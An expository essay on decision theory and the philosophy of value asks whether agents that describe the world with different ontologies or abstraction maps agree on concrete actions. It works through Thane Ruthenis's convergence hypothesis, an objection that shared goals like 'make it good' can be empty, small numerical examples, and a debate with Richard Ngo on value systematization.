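# Whether agents with different ontologies agree on what to do

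## Abstraction, ontology and the hope that values converge

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on its preferences, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Agents describe the world in different terms. A cook sees a dinner where a chemist sees proteins and fats, and a chess program has no term for dinner. Whether such agents can still agree on what to do matters whenever one agent acts on behalf of another. The question belongs to the philosophy of language as much as to decision theory.

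A forum exchange about human values that began in December 2023 raised one version of the question. People who disagree about particulars often agree in general terms, and hardly anyone objects to "make things good". The exchange was mainly about whether this agreement extends to concrete actions, or whether people can accept the same general words and still mean quite different actions by them.

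### The basic terms

An *ontology* is the set of states, objects and actions in which an agent describes the world. Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. In computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, ontology concerns what people assume to exist in some domain for some computational purpose, whether or not it ultimately exists. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the word for the model of its environment with which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model and the agent later replaces the model, the goal may no longer refer to anything definite.

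Suppose tonight's dinner could be fresh pizza, fresh fish, burnt pizza or spoiled fish. Each of these is a *low-level state*, a detailed description of the world. A physicist's low-level states would specify the position of every atom. A guest who only wants to know whether to stay for the meal needs just two *high-level states*, "edible" and "ruined". These are coarser descriptions, each of which can cover many low-level states.

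The *abstraction map* is the function *f* that assigns each low-level state *l* to a high-level state *h*, so that *f*(*l*) = *h*. Here *f* assigns fresh pizza and fresh fish to "edible", and burnt pizza and spoiled fish to "ruined". A *cell* is the set of all low-level states that the map assigns to one high-level state, so the cell of "edible" contains fresh pizza and fresh fish. The map loses information, because someone who knows only that the dinner is edible can't tell whether it is pizza or fish.

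A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "stay if the dinner is edible, leave if it is ruined". A *utility function* gives each state a number that represents how much the agent prefers it. A guest who likes pizza might give fresh pizza a 10, fresh fish a 4 and either ruined dinner a 0. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling all the numbers would not change the guest's choices.

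### Two ontologies that lead to the same moves

Two agents can have quite different ontologies and still choose the same actions. Imagine two game-playing programs, Susan and Greg. Susan can add whole numbers and plays a game in which two players take turns claiming an unclaimed number from 1 to 9. The first player to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Greg can find patterns on a grid and plays ordinary tic-tac-toe, in which the first player to fill a row, column or diagonal of a three-by-three grid wins.

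These are the same game. If the top row of the grid holds the numbers 2, 7, 6, the middle row 9, 5, 1 and the bottom row 4, 3, 8, then every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three different numbers from 1 to 9 do. If the first player has claimed 2, 6 and 4 and the opponent has claimed 8 and 7, then in Susan's terms the first player threatens to win with either 9 (2 + 9 + 4) or 5 (6 + 5 + 4), and the opponent can take only one of them. In Greg's terms the first player holds three corners, with the left column and a diagonal both open. In any position, Susan's best moves are also Greg's once someone translates the numbers into squares. So in at least some cases agents with different ontologies agree on what to do.

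That agreement depends on the rules of this one game. If the target changes from 15 to 16, Susan only has to change one number. There are still eight winning sets, such as 1, 6 and 9, but none forms a line on the grid, so Greg would have to learn eight patterns with no visible connection. If instead the diagonals stop counting, the change is easy for Greg, while Susan needs an odd extra rule that a set of 5 and two even numbers does not count. Someone who had only watched the two programs play the original game perfectly could not tell which of them would adapt easily to which change.

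The translation between Susan and Greg works because each number corresponds to exactly one square, so no detail is lost. An abstraction map does lose detail, because it maps many states to one, and the hope that human values converge relies on this loss.

### Pizza, seafood and tasty food

Thane Ruthenis set out the hope that values converge in *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, a LessWrong post dated 20 December 2023 (mirrored on GreaterWrong, 2023). People who talk of aiming for a good future, whether by aligning advanced AI with human values or in some other way, assume that humanity as a whole would judge some futures to be good. Ruthenis asks whether that assumption has a theoretical basis.

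In his example, one person loves pizza and hates seafood so much that just knowing it exists somewhere offends them. Another person loves seafood and hates pizza. Each person's perfect world lacks the other's favourite dish, so no world is perfect for both. Yet both could be happy enough in a world where people eat what they find tasty and never have to deal with the food they hate. They disagree about particular dishes, but at the level of food in general, both want it to be tasty.

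Ruthenis hypothesizes that human values as a whole behave like this. At some very high level of abstraction, most people's preferences would converge to the same utility function over some variable, which he suggests could be human flourishing, human empowerment or "eudaimonia" (the Greek philosophers' word for a life that goes well). He limits the claim to most people because some people's central wish is to kill everyone or to make others suffer, and he does not expect a world that is perfect for both them and their neighbours.

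A goal at this level of abstraction is appealing partly because it leaves a great deal open. An agent working to bring about utopia would be aiming at an enormous set of world-states, with no reason to prefer one of them to another. Ruthenis therefore expects it to let people change, form new relationships and reorganise their societies, and to step in only where events drifted towards something nightmarish.

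### Translating a utility function upwards

To say that two people's preferences become the same at a higher level, one needs a rule for carrying a preference up to that level. Ruthenis's rule is that the utility of a high-level state is the expected utility of the low-level states in its cell. For each low-level state in the cell, multiply its utility by the probability of that state given the high-level state, then add up the results:

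*U*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*l* | *h*) · *U*(*l*), with the sum taken over every *l* for which *f*(*l*) = *h*.

The probabilities *P*(*l* | *h*) come from the agent's knowledge of which details *l* usually accompany *h*. Ruthenis gives the example of asking how happy one's grandmother is likely to be, given a certain state of the world economy. He adds that the rule is rough and leaves out many complications.

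Applied to the four dinners, with each dish in a cell equally likely, the rule gives the following.

| State | Pizza lover | Seafood lover |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh pizza | 10 | 4 |
| Fresh fish | 4 | 10 |
| Burnt pizza | 0 | 0 |
| Spoiled fish | 0 | 0 |
| "Edible" | 7 | 7 |
| "Ruined" | 0 | 0 |

"Edible" is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 to the pizza lover and 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 to the seafood lover. Their utility functions conflict over fresh dishes but are the same over high-level states.

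The exact match depends on the numbers chosen. If the kitchen serves fish on nine evenings out of ten, "edible" is worth 4.6 to the pizza lover and 9.4 to the seafood lover. Both still rank "edible" above "ruined", and only the ranking matters for a choice between those two states. But the rankings can also differ. If the pizza lover detests fish and rates it at −20, then with equal odds "edible" is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, and the pizza lover would rather have a ruined dinner than risk the fish. At those odds, the two disagree whenever the pizza lover's utility for fish is below −10. Ruthenis allows for something like this when he says that both people end up happy enough only as long as hating a food is not the core value that dominates their whole personality.

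The table also depends on the assumption that both guests sort dinners into "edible" and "ruined" in the same way. A commenter on the post doubted that this holds for people who want different things. Ruthenis defended it by appealing to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide variety of agents come to use the same abstractions because the world favours those abstractions.

### The counting argument

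Ruthenis uses a counting argument to explain why we should expect convergence in general, and not just in examples chosen to show it. Higher levels of abstraction contain fewer variables, as there are fewer countries than people and fewer galaxies than stars. Each variable also has fewer states, since a person has fewer moods than there are ways to arrange the atoms of a brain. Fewer distinct preferences are therefore possible at the higher level, so some preferences that conflict at the lower level must become the same one.

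There are 24 ways to rank the four dinners without ties, but only two ways to rank "edible" and "ruined". If two agents' utilities for the dinners were random, they would rank all four dinners alike one time in 24. Under the translation rule (again with equal odds within each cell), they would rank the two high-level states alike half the time.

Ruthenis claims only that the argument "slightly supports" the hypothesis, and it would be hard to claim more. Two people who each picked one of the two orders at random would also agree half the time. Having fewer high-level states makes agreement more frequent because there is less to disagree about, and with a single state everyone would agree completely because there would be nothing to rank. But the counting argument gives no reason for people to favor one of the two orders instead of dividing evenly between them. For that, their tastes must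 already have something in common. The pizza lover and the seafood lover both want to avoid a ruined dinner, but we could not have inferred that from the number of states.

### From one person to humanity

An agent can repeat the translation, moving from atoms to people, then to social groups, countries and civilisation. Ruthenis expects more and more values to merge at higher levels. For example, "I like Bob and Alice" becomes "I like people", and at the highest level the agent may value only one variable.

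He thinks of this as a way to save effort. A person has many preferences, explicit and implicit, about both rules and outcomes, and working out from scratch which plan satisfies them all would take far too much computation. So the person puts them into a common format, looks for conflicts, replaces conflicting values with simpler ones that lead to the same choices, and translates the result upwards into more general values. This succeeds if the simplified values lead to the same actions as the original ones would have, given enough time to think. The translation into general values can meet this standard only for some choices. A pizza lover who consulted only the value of "edible" would be indifferent between fresh pizza and fresh fish, so the detailed preferences have to stay in use alongside the general one.

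Applied to people, the strong form of the hypothesis is that everyone has approximately the same utility function at the highest level. Ruthenis does not rely on this. If the functions differ, he would multiply them. He would not add them because of the "utility monster", a being that gets so much utility out of everything that the largest sum comes from giving it whatever it wants. Suppose one plan gives two people utilities of 20 and 1, and another gives them 10 each. The first plan has the larger sum (21 against 20), but the second has the larger product (100 against 20). Multiplying is a way to deal fairly with people whose values have not converged, and it could be a good one even if the hypothesis is false.

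Ruthenis also wonders whether humanity has been pursuing the shared goal all along. If pizza lovers hold power for one century and seafood lovers for the next, their policies on particular dishes cancel out, while both push towards tasty food. That might explain why the world has mostly become better over time. He does not believe this strongly and grants that the process may be too noisy for the description to be useful.

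### Preferences about how to reflect

Ruthenis presents convergence as a hypothesis and takes some comfort in being able to state it coherently, since that makes it possible to test one day. The major problem, he says, is that people have preferences about the procedure itself. Someone choosing whose life to save may refuse to take money into account, and so block a translation that the procedure would carry out. Someone else may decide that a petty liking for pizza should not influence the future of humanity, and leave it out before translating anything. A person who wants to be good but would get a thrill from stealing often drops the wish to steal, rather than looking for a compromise in which the thrill counts whenever theft harms nobody.

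None of these people is making a mistake that a better calculation would correct, because they are using their values to decide how their values should develop. Ruthenis worries that simulating a person's mind may then be the only way to find out what their preferences amount to. Even a simulation might not settle the matter, because the same person could reach very different and equally legitimate conclusions depending on what they encountered first. He still thinks people follow something like his procedure most of the time. But he thinks preferences about reflection are often crucial when they do play a role, and he is not sure there is an elegant way to handle them.

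## The argument that agreement about abstract actions can be empty

The pizza lover and the seafood lover agree about "edible" and "ruined" only because they put the same dinners in the same cells. A comment on *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, apparently by Charlie Steiner, questioned whether people who want different things do this. Steiner has a doctorate in condensed matter physics and writes independently about value learning (how a machine could learn what people want).

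The commenter accepted that each step up in abstraction leaves less to disagree about. But a preference over high-level states doesn't determine what to do until someone connects those states to low-level ones, and there are many ways to connect them. Agents who rank the high-level states the same way can still disagree about which connection to use.

Suppose there are eight low-level states and two high-level ones, "good" and "bad". There are 40,320 ways to rank the eight states without ties but only two ways to rank "good" and "bad", and almost everyone picks the same one. However, each of the eight states can be classed as either "good" or "bad", which gives 2⁸ = 256 abstraction maps, or 254 if each label must be used at least once. Two people who both rank "good" above "bad" but pick their maps at random from the 254 would have the same map only one time in 254. Ruthenis counted the rankings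 but not the maps, because he assumed that everyone shares one map.

The commenter's first example was the phrase "eat good food". If one person thinks good food is pizza and another thinks it is fish, they use the same phrase for different functions. One function assigns fresh pizza to "good food" and fresh fish to "bad food", and the other does the opposite. The commenter added that the two people will never reach the same function, however far up they go in abstraction.

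That is a little too strong. Suppose both people go up one more level using the same map *g*. If *g* puts "good food" and "bad food" together, say under "food", their difference over fresh fish disappears and they have the same function, but neither can prefer good food to bad at that level. With only two states to start from, going up removes the difference only by removing the preference too. In an ontology with more states, the difference can disappear while some preference remains. Two people who disagree about whether a dish is "excellent" or "fair" could both count it as "edible" at the next level and still prefer "edible" to "ruined".

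The commenter's main example has two states, "good" and "bad", and two actions, "stay" and "swap". Almost everyone who describes the world this way will choose to stay if things are good and swap if they are bad. But if two people disagree completely about which low-level states are good, they will also disagree completely about which low-level actions swap bad for good. The commenter concluded that in that case the abstraction "hasn't really bought us anything".

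### The four premises

"Swap from bad to good" is an *abstract action*, an action described only by what it does to high-level states. A *realisation* of it is a concrete action that falls under it, such as throwing out the spoiled fish and ordering a pizza. In these terms the argument has four premises:

1. In a coarse enough ontology, nearly everyone recommends the same abstract action.
2. Agents care about concrete outcomes.
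3. An abstract action guides what an agent does only through a map that connects it to concrete actions.
4. Agents who want different things may use different maps.

It follows that agreement about an abstract action need not reduce disagreement about concrete ones.

The second premise also covers people whose values are themselves abstract. A guest who cares only whether dinner is edible has no preference between pizza and fish, but still cares whether the food on the table is edible, and that food is a concrete thing.

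The third premise is hard to deny, since nobody can carry out "swap from bad to good" without doing something in particular. To choose what to do, an agent has to decide which of the available results would count as good.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Ruthenis rejected it by appealing to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Steiner made a related claim, that human values have many possible abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that this need not be a great obstacle, because what matters is which abstractions AI systems would actually use. The fourth premise says only that agents *may* use different maps. It would be false of agents that all settled on one map, but showing that agents often share a map would not refute it.

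The conclusion is equally modest. "Need not" means only that agents could agree on the abstract action and still disagree about concrete actions as much as before, so one consistent example is enough to prove the conclusion.

### Eight states and one policy

A small world has eight states, numbered 1 to 8. From any state, an agent can take the action "go to state *k*" for any *k*, including the current state, and the action always works. Agent A counts states 1 to 4 as good, and agent B counts states 5 to 8 as good. Both follow the policy "stay if good, swap if bad". Here "stay" means staying within the states the agent counts as good, so A in state 2 can move to 1, 3 or 4.

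If the world is in state 2, A wants to stay and would accept any of states 1 to 4, while B wants to swap and would accept any of states 5 to 8. If the world is in state 6, B wants to stay and A wants to swap. No move suits both of them in any state. If A gets to choose, B will regard every result as bad. The two agents have exactly the same abstract policy, but sharing it has not brought their choices any closer together.

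Now suppose that B counts states 3 to 6 as good instead. The two agents classify four of the eight states alike, since both count 3 and 4 as good and 7 and 8 as bad. In states 7 and 8 they both choose "swap". But A would go to 1, 2, 3 or 4 and B would go to 3, 4, 5 or 6, so they share only half of their targets.

If A picks one of states 1 to 4 at random, B will count the result as good half the time. The same would be true if A picked from all eight states at random. So on average, B gains nothing from A trying to make things good instead of moving at random.

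B does gain with other maps. In the table below, A always counts states 1 to 4 as good, and the last column assumes that A picks one of them at random.

| States B counts as good | States both classify alike | Targets both accept | Chance that B counts A's choice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 of 8 | none | 0% |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 of 8 | 3, 4 | 50% |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 of 8 | 2, 3, 4 | 75% |
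| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 of 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% |

A and B have the same abstract policy in every row, so someone who knew only that they both want to make things good could not tell which row described them. In the bottom row their agreement is worth a great deal, because either one could choose for both without ever producing a state that the other counts as bad. That would be true even if they ranked the four good states differently, as the agents do in Ruthenis's own reply to the objection. So abstract agreement can be empty, but it isn't always. How much it is worth depends on how far the two maps overlap.

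Whether the agents use the same word in a given state is a poor guide to whether they can cooperate. In the second row again, with the world in state 1, A says "stay" and B says "swap", but going to state 3 suits both. Conversely, suppose A counts only states 1 and 2 as good, B counts only 5 and 6 as good, and the world is in state 8. Both say that things are bad and that someone should swap them for something good, but no move is acceptable to both. Similarly, a monarchist and an anarchist who agree that the republic must go could campaign together for years even though no form of government would satisfy them both.

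### Why any utility function supports "make it good"

A version of the first premise is provable for any agent, human or not, that isn't indifferent between all states.

Take any utility function *U*, and choose a cut-off *c* so that at least one state has a utility of *c* or more and at least one has less. Call a state "good" if its utility is at least *c*, and "bad" otherwise. Then for any good state *l* and any bad state *m*,

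*U*(*l*) ≥ *c* > *U*(*m*).

An agent therefore always gains by moving from a bad state to a good one and always loses by doing the reverse. So whatever the agent likes, its best policy in these terms is to stay if things are good and swap if they are bad.

Ruthenis's rule for translating a utility function upwards gives the same result. It makes the utility of "good" an average of numbers that are all at least *c*, and the utility of "bad" an average of numbers that are all below *c*, so "good" has the higher utility whatever the probabilities are. In the dinner example, a strong enough hatred of fish could make "edible" worse than "ruined", because "edible" covered fish whether or not the guest liked it. That can't happen here, because each agent's preferences decide what goes in the "good" cell.

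It follows that learning that someone wants to "make it good" tells us nothing about what they want. Suppose we start with a probability *P*(*U*) for each utility function that an agent might have. Every one of these functions supports the policy, so the probability that the agent endorses it is 1 whichever function is the true one. By Bayes' theorem,

*P*(*U* | endorses) = 1 × *P*(*U*) / 1 = *P*(*U*).

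The agent's endorsement doesn't change the probabilities. A statement about a particular state is far more informative. If A says that state 3 is good, that rules out half of the 254 possible maps, the 127 that put state 3 in the bad cell.

Ruthenis had to exclude sadists from his convergence hypothesis, but the policy "make it good", in the sense used in the proof, applies to them too. Someone whose utility rises with other people's pain can choose a cut-off, call the more painful states good, and adopt the same policy as everyone else. If a sadist can join an agreement without changing any of his plans, the agreement is not evidence that people's values converge.

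Another commenter on Ruthenis's post made a similar point about utility functions. Ruthenis had claimed that moral rules such as "killing is bad" are equivalent to utility functions. The commenter replied that any behaviour can be encoded as a utility function, so such an equivalence can usually be found but is not always meaningful. For any agent, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it acts as it in fact would, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximises this utility function whatever it does. So knowing only that an agent maximises some utility function does not help us predict its behaviour.

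The proof works because each agent draws the line between good and bad according to its own preferences. Agreement is informative if something other than those preferences fixes the cells. Suppose every agent has to use the cells {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, under neutral names such as "State A" and "State B". An agent could then prefer either one, and if nearly all of them preferred the first, they would have a real preference in common. Ruthenis had this kind of agreement in mind, so his hypothesis is not trivial, but the fact that everyone endorses "make things good" does not support it.

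Ruthenis also defended the food example by arguing that the pizza lover and the seafood lover can both prefer food that the eater finds tasty. The commenter agreed that this is a good abstraction which both people can recognise, but denied that it is still an abstraction of their *values*, because it no longer recommends particular actions as someone's values can.

The rule "give people food they find tasty" is not empty, because a cook who knows what each guest likes can follow it, and would break it by serving the pizza lover fish. But wanting pizza for oneself does not commit anyone to wanting fish for somebody else, and Ruthenis's pizza lover would prefer a world without seafood. Someone who accepts the rule cares about other people's tastes as well as their own.

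### Disagreements about facts, means and words

People can also clash over what to do because they disagree about the facts, about how to achieve something, or about the meaning of a word. The eight-state example rules out all three causes. Both agents know which state the world is in, every action works, and each can find out which states the other calls good.

Suppose A and B both count states 1 to 4 as good. If A thinks the world is in state 2 and B thinks it is in state 7, A will want to stay and B will want to swap. This is a disagreement about a fact, and they can settle it by checking. If they both know the world is in state 7 and both want to reach state 3, they may still disagree about which of two levers will take them there. They can settle that by trying a lever. Or B may have learned to use "bad" for what A calls "good". If B then promises to keep things bad, A will be alarmed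 until someone explains the difference and they find they want the same moves.

If A counts 1 to 4 as good and B counts 5 to 8 as good, they seem to agree only because they both use the word "good". Once A says "A-good" and B says "B-good", it becomes obvious that they never had the same aim. Explaining the words in an ordinary verbal dispute has the opposite effect, because it shows that people who seemed to disagree don't.

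In psychology, *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between *divergence*, where two agents judge the same thing differently, and *misalignment*, where they represent it differently. One of its examples is the conflict between Galileo and Pope Urban VIII over whether the sun is the centre of the universe. Their divergence on this claim, measured as the difference between the probabilities they gave it, was large. But the early sun-centred and Earth-centred models made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. Someone who asked the two men only whether there would be an eclipse on a certain date would have concluded that they agreed.

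Misalignment and divergence can each occur without the other. Oktar and colleagues give the example of compulsory vaccination. Two people with different beliefs about which institutions develop vaccines can reach the same judgement about a mandate if each trusts the institutions they believe to be responsible. Two other people may both believe that vaccines come from scientific research and still reach opposite judgements, because only one of them trusts academic research. A survey that asked only where vaccines come from would not reveal the source of that disagreement.

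Galileo and the Pope would have agreed about most particular observations and disagreed about the general structure behind them, which makes no difference to someone who only wants to predict eclipses. A and B, who both want to "make it good" but have different maps, instead agree about the general policy and disagree about particular states. Their disagreement matters because an agent who acts has to choose a particular state.

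Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking people how similar various pairs of things are and comparing their answers. We can do the same with the eight states by asking each agent, for each of the 28 pairs, whether the two states belong in the same cell. If A counts 1 to 4 as good and B counts 5 to 8 as good, they give the same answer for all 28 pairs, because they divide the world the same way and disagree only about which half is good. By this measure, the commenter's case of complete disagreement is a conflict of values between agents who share an ontology. If B counts 3 to 6 as good instead, the two agents give the same answer for only 12 pairs, because they divide the world differently. The agents would agree to "make it good" in both cases, so that agreement doesn't show whether they differ in values or in ontology.

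What might help resolve a disagreement depends on the kind of difference behind it. People often try supplying more information, but Oktar and colleagues point out that this can fail, or even push people further apart, when they represent the evidence differently. Suppose two people hear the same source argue that humans are changing the climate. If one thinks the source usually tells the truth and the other thinks it usually doesn't, hearing more from it will move their views further apart. In the dispute over the solar system, both sides could explain why the stars look the same size all year. Supporters of the Earth-centred model said the stars are always equally far away, and supporters of the sun-centred model said they are too distant for the Earth's movement to make a visible difference. Observations of Venus were more useful because the two models made different predictions about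 its cycles.

No observation could do the same for A and B, who already agree about everything observable in their world. They can, however, ask each other about particular states. One question may be enough to estimate how far apart two people are on one judgement, but Oktar and colleagues note that detecting misalignment takes at least a range of judgements. In the small world, A could learn B's whole map by asking eight yes-or-no questions. But the number of states grows very quickly with the amount of detail. A world with 10 features that can each be present or absent has 1,024 states, and one with 30 has more than a billion. People who want to know whether they mean the same thing by "good" can therefore ask about only a small sample of cases, and have to guess how the other person would classify the rest.

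## Agents who share an abstraction but rank its members differently

In the eight-state example, the two agents agreed only about the word "good", because each had its own abstraction map. Ruthenis answered the commenter with a model in which both agents share a map and differ only in their preferences.

The model has six low-level states, *a* to *f*, and two high-level states, *x* and *y*. The map assigns *a*, *b* and *c* to *x*, and *d*, *e* and *f* to *y*. Ruthenis calls the map objective, since neither agent's preferences decide which low-level states belong to which high-level state. Agent A likes *a* best, then *b*, then *c*. Agent B ranks these three in the reverse order. Both think *d*, *e* and *f* are about equally bad, and far worse than the other three.

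Ruthenis gave only these rankings. The following numbers fit them, with the last two rows calculated by his translation rule at equal odds.

| State | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 | 6 |
| *b* | 8 | 8 |
| *c* | 6 | 10 |
| *d*, *e*, *f* | 0 | 0 |
| *x* (average) | 8 | 8 |
| *y* (average) | 0 | 0 |

Both agents prefer *x* to *y*, and both gain by acting on this agreement. A random choice among all six states would give each agent 4 on average. A random choice among the members of *x* would give each agent 8 on average and never less than 6.

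The commenter objected that moving up to *x* and *y* had not saved the agents any work, because they had to go back to the low-level states to settle on *b* as a compromise, and they could just as well have fought over *a* and *c*. Ruthenis replied that settling on *b* is optional. Once both agents have agreed on *x*, they can instead agree to pick one of its members at random, without comparing their low-level preferences any further.

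With the numbers above, they lose nothing on average by this, since a random pick from *x* gives each of them 8 on average and *b* gives each of them 8 for certain. That is true only because *b* is exactly halfway between *a* and *c* for both. If *b* were worth 9 to each, a random pick would give them about 8.3, and they would do better to choose *b*. If *b* were worth 7, their best option would be to toss a coin between *a* and *c*, which gives each of them 8 on average. Agents who never evaluate the members of *x* separately can't tell which of these cases they are in.

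### The flatworm

The commenter then suggested a different pair of agents, a person and a flatworm. Here *a* is the person's ideal world, *b* is the current world, *c* is the flatworm's ideal world, and *d*, *e* and *f* are worlds designed to be bad for both. The rankings still fit Ruthenis's model, but the commenter would not stop trying to improve the world just because a flatworm prefers the status quo, and would not be "happy enough" in a flatworm utopia.

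Suppose that *a* is worth 100 to the person, *b* is worth 10, *c* is worth 9 and the rest are worth 0, while the flatworm keeps B's numbers. The person's average for *x* is now about 39.7, so the person still ranks *x* above *y*. But the person gets 91 less from *c* than from *a*, and only 9 more from *c* than from *y*. The worst member of *x* now gives the person 9% of the most the person could get, compared with 60% for A in the first version.

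State *b* no longer looks like a sensible compromise either. It gives the person 10, while a random pick from *x* gives 39.7 on average, and the flatworm gets 8 in both cases.

Ruthenis answered that the person would presumably be quite happy in *c* compared with the deliberately bad worlds. That is true, but it compares *c* with *y*, and nobody disputed that *x* is better than *y*. The person is complaining about the difference between *c* and *a*. The commenter concluded that which bargains a person would accept, and how the person would feel about them, are "not safe to abstract away".

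### How much the choice within a cell can cost

These two cases differ in how much the agents' utilities vary inside a cell. The *spread* of a cell is the difference between an agent's highest and lowest utility in it. Suppose that no cell has a spread greater than *d*, and that the agent finds the cell with the highest average utility, *h*\*, and accepts any member of it, *l*. Then *l* is at most 2*d* worse than the best state overall, *m*.

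To see why, let *h*′ be the cell that contains *m*.

1. *U*(*m*) ≤ *U*(*h*′) + *d*. The average of *h*′ can't be below its lowest member, and that member is at most *d* below *m*.
2. *U*(*h*′) ≤ *U*(*h*\*), because *h*\* has the best average.
3. *U*(*h*\*) ≤ *U*(*l*) + *d*. The average of *h*\* can't be above its highest member, and that member is at most *d* above *l*.

Together these give *U*(*m*) ≤ *U*(*l*) + 2*d*.

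If the best state is in the chosen cell, the loss is at most *d*, as in both examples, where A can lose 4 and the person can lose 91. The loss can be close to 2*d* when the best state is in another cell and is much better than that cell's average, while the state the agent gets is much worse than the chosen cell's average. Suppose one cell contains states worth 20 and 10, and the state worth 20 comes up 1% of the time, so the average is 10.1. Another contains states worth 11 and 1, and the state worth 1 comes up 1% of the time, so the average is 10.9. The agent chooses the second cell and may end up with 1 when it could have had 20. In that case it loses 19, and 2*d* is 20.

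When two agents agree about which cell is best, the bound applies to each of them with that agent's own *d*. If both have a small *d*, either can let the other choose without losing much. For the person in the flatworm example, 2*d* is 182, but the best state is worth 100 and the worst is worth 0, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

A finer map makes the spread smaller but can bring the disagreement back. If A and B from the first model split *x* into {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}, the largest spread falls from 4 to 2. But A's averages for {*a*, *b*} and {*c*} are 9 and 6, and B's are 7 and 10, so they no longer agree about which cell is best. If they put all six states in one cell, the spread is 10, and the map leaves out every difference they care about. Coarser descriptions therefore make agreement more likely but leave more of what each agent wants undecided.

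### Averages depend on who chooses

The probabilities in the translation rule can also determine which cell an agent prefers. Suppose the three members of *x* are worth 10, 8 and −20 to A, and *y* is worth 0. If the three members are equally likely, *x* is worth about −0.7, so A prefers *y*. If the first two each have a probability of 45% and the third 10%, *x* is worth 4.5 + 3.6 − 2 = 6.1, so A prefers *x*. As long as the first two are equally likely, A prefers *x* whenever the probability of the third is below 9/29, or about 31%.

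Two agents with the same map and the same utilities can rank *x* and *y* differently because they expect different underlying states. They could settle the disagreement by finding out how often each state usually occurs, but those frequencies apply only if *x* comes about in the usual way. Someone who sets out to produce *x* will choose a particular state within it, such as the one they like best.

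| How *x* comes about | What *x* is worth to A |
|---|---|
| A chooses the state | 10 |
| Events take their usual course (45%, 45%, 10%) | 6.1 |
| Someone picks at random | −0.7 |
| B chooses the state | −20 |

If A decides from the usual course of events that *x* is better than *y* and asks B to bring about *x*, A will get −20, even if B understands the request and does what A asked. Similarly, using the state of the world economy to guess a grandmother's happiness, as Ruthenis suggested, may work well enough while the economy grows in the usual ways, but not if a government makes it grow by cutting her pension.

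If the spread is small, none of this matters much. The 2*d* bound holds for any probabilities, because an average lies between the lowest and highest values in a cell. But if the spread is large and someone else will choose, A should look at the worst member of *x* as well as the average. In Ruthenis's model the worst member is worth 6, still well above *y*.

### People who value the abstraction itself

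The commenter's second premise, that agents care about concrete outcomes, threatens agreement less when an agent cares about something abstract.

Suppose two guests are at dinner, one who likes pizza and one who likes fish, and each can get either dish. There are four ways to serve them. If both get their favourite, two people eat what they like. If both get the same dish, one person does, and if each gets the other's favourite, nobody does. Someone who only wants people to eat what they like will care only about that number. Every arrangement in a cell is then worth the same to them, so *d* is 0.

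If both guests have this value, they agree about the abstract goal and so will rank all four dinners the same way, even though one eats pizza and the other eats fish. They can find out which dinner belongs in which cell by asking each other what they like.

Most people probably have a mixture of values. Suppose the pizza lover gets 5 for each person who eats what they like, plus 3 if there is no fish on the table. Favourites for both guests are then worth 10, pizza for both is worth 8, fish for both is worth 5 and the mixed-up plates are worth 0, so this guest still chooses favourites for both. But if the absence of fish is worth 7 instead of 3, pizza for both is worth 12, and the guest chooses that even though the other person goes without fish. The two dinners at which one person is satisfied are in the same cell, and their values differ by exactly what the absence of fish is worth to the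 guest.

So the worth of the agreement depends on how much the guests care about the shared goal compared with their private ones.

### Does abstracting a value change it?

Someone who starts out wanting pizza might come to care about tasty food in general, and then mind less which dish other people get. Ruthenis and Richard Ngo debated whether to expect this. Ngo, an AI researcher, has written about *value systematization*, the process in which an agent replaces many narrow values with fewer, more general ones. He thought that finding a higher-level abstraction often changes how people think about the things below it, sometimes dramatically. Ruthenis thought that translating a value into a higher-level abstraction normally leaves the original value unchanged.

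Ruthenis imagined an agent that already has a perfect model of the world and loves two people, Alice and Bob. If this agent makes plans on the scale of countries, it may find it useful to improve the whole human economy, but it will do so only for the sake of Alice and Bob. Ngo agreed about this agent, and asked why humans' general goals don't stay subordinate in the same way. Ruthenis answered that people learn their values as they go along and never entirely stop. Ngo thought it more important that people have incomplete models of the world, and that systematizing their values gives them clearer preferences in more situations.

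If Ruthenis is right about the agent with the perfect model, its agreement with others can be fragile. Another agent might also want a stronger economy, but as a means to a different end, because it loves Carol and Dan. The two could work together for a long time, but they would disagree about a reform that made the economy grow and bankrupted Alice.

Ruthenis first argued that our feelings about our friends don't change when we learn to think about social groups and countries. Ngo replied that they often do, since many students with strong political beliefs come to feel differently about friends on the other side. Ruthenis conceded that people were a messy example and used a gear in a large machine instead. Someone who wants the gear to turn once a minute, and who understands the gear correctly, has no reason to want anything else after learning what the whole machine does.

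Ngo thought a person's values might change. The person may at first care about a particular gear, which happens to drive a piston, and later come to care about whichever gear drives the piston. If the gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms, it may be hard to say what counts as the same gear, and "the gear that drives the piston" may be a much simpler thing to value. Ruthenis thought the person was instead discovering what they had valued all along. People can't inspect their values directly, but they can learn about them by considering a new question, such as what they would want if someone swapped the gears.

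Whether two agents agree depends little on which description is right. Suppose two people both want "this gear" to turn, and a mechanic then moves it to a shelf and puts a new one in its place. One person may care about the gear on the shelf and the other about the gear in the machine. They agreed in every earlier case, but systematizing their values has made them disagree. Systematizing could just as easily remove a disagreement between other people, for example if two people who each cared about their own friends both came to care about everyone.

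By the end, Ruthenis and Ngo were closer than they had seemed. Ngo accepted Ruthenis's claim that an agent will never want to change a value if it conflicts with no other value and the agent's model of the thing it values is accurate. Ngo claimed that agents will systematize their values if they value simplicity, or if they have incomplete ontologies and want clear preferences across many situations. Ruthenis doubted that the wish for simplicity is strong enough to cause this often, and pointed out that the simplest values are no values at all. Neither had evidence about how often systematizing values changes what people want in particular cases, or whether it makes different people's wishes more alike.

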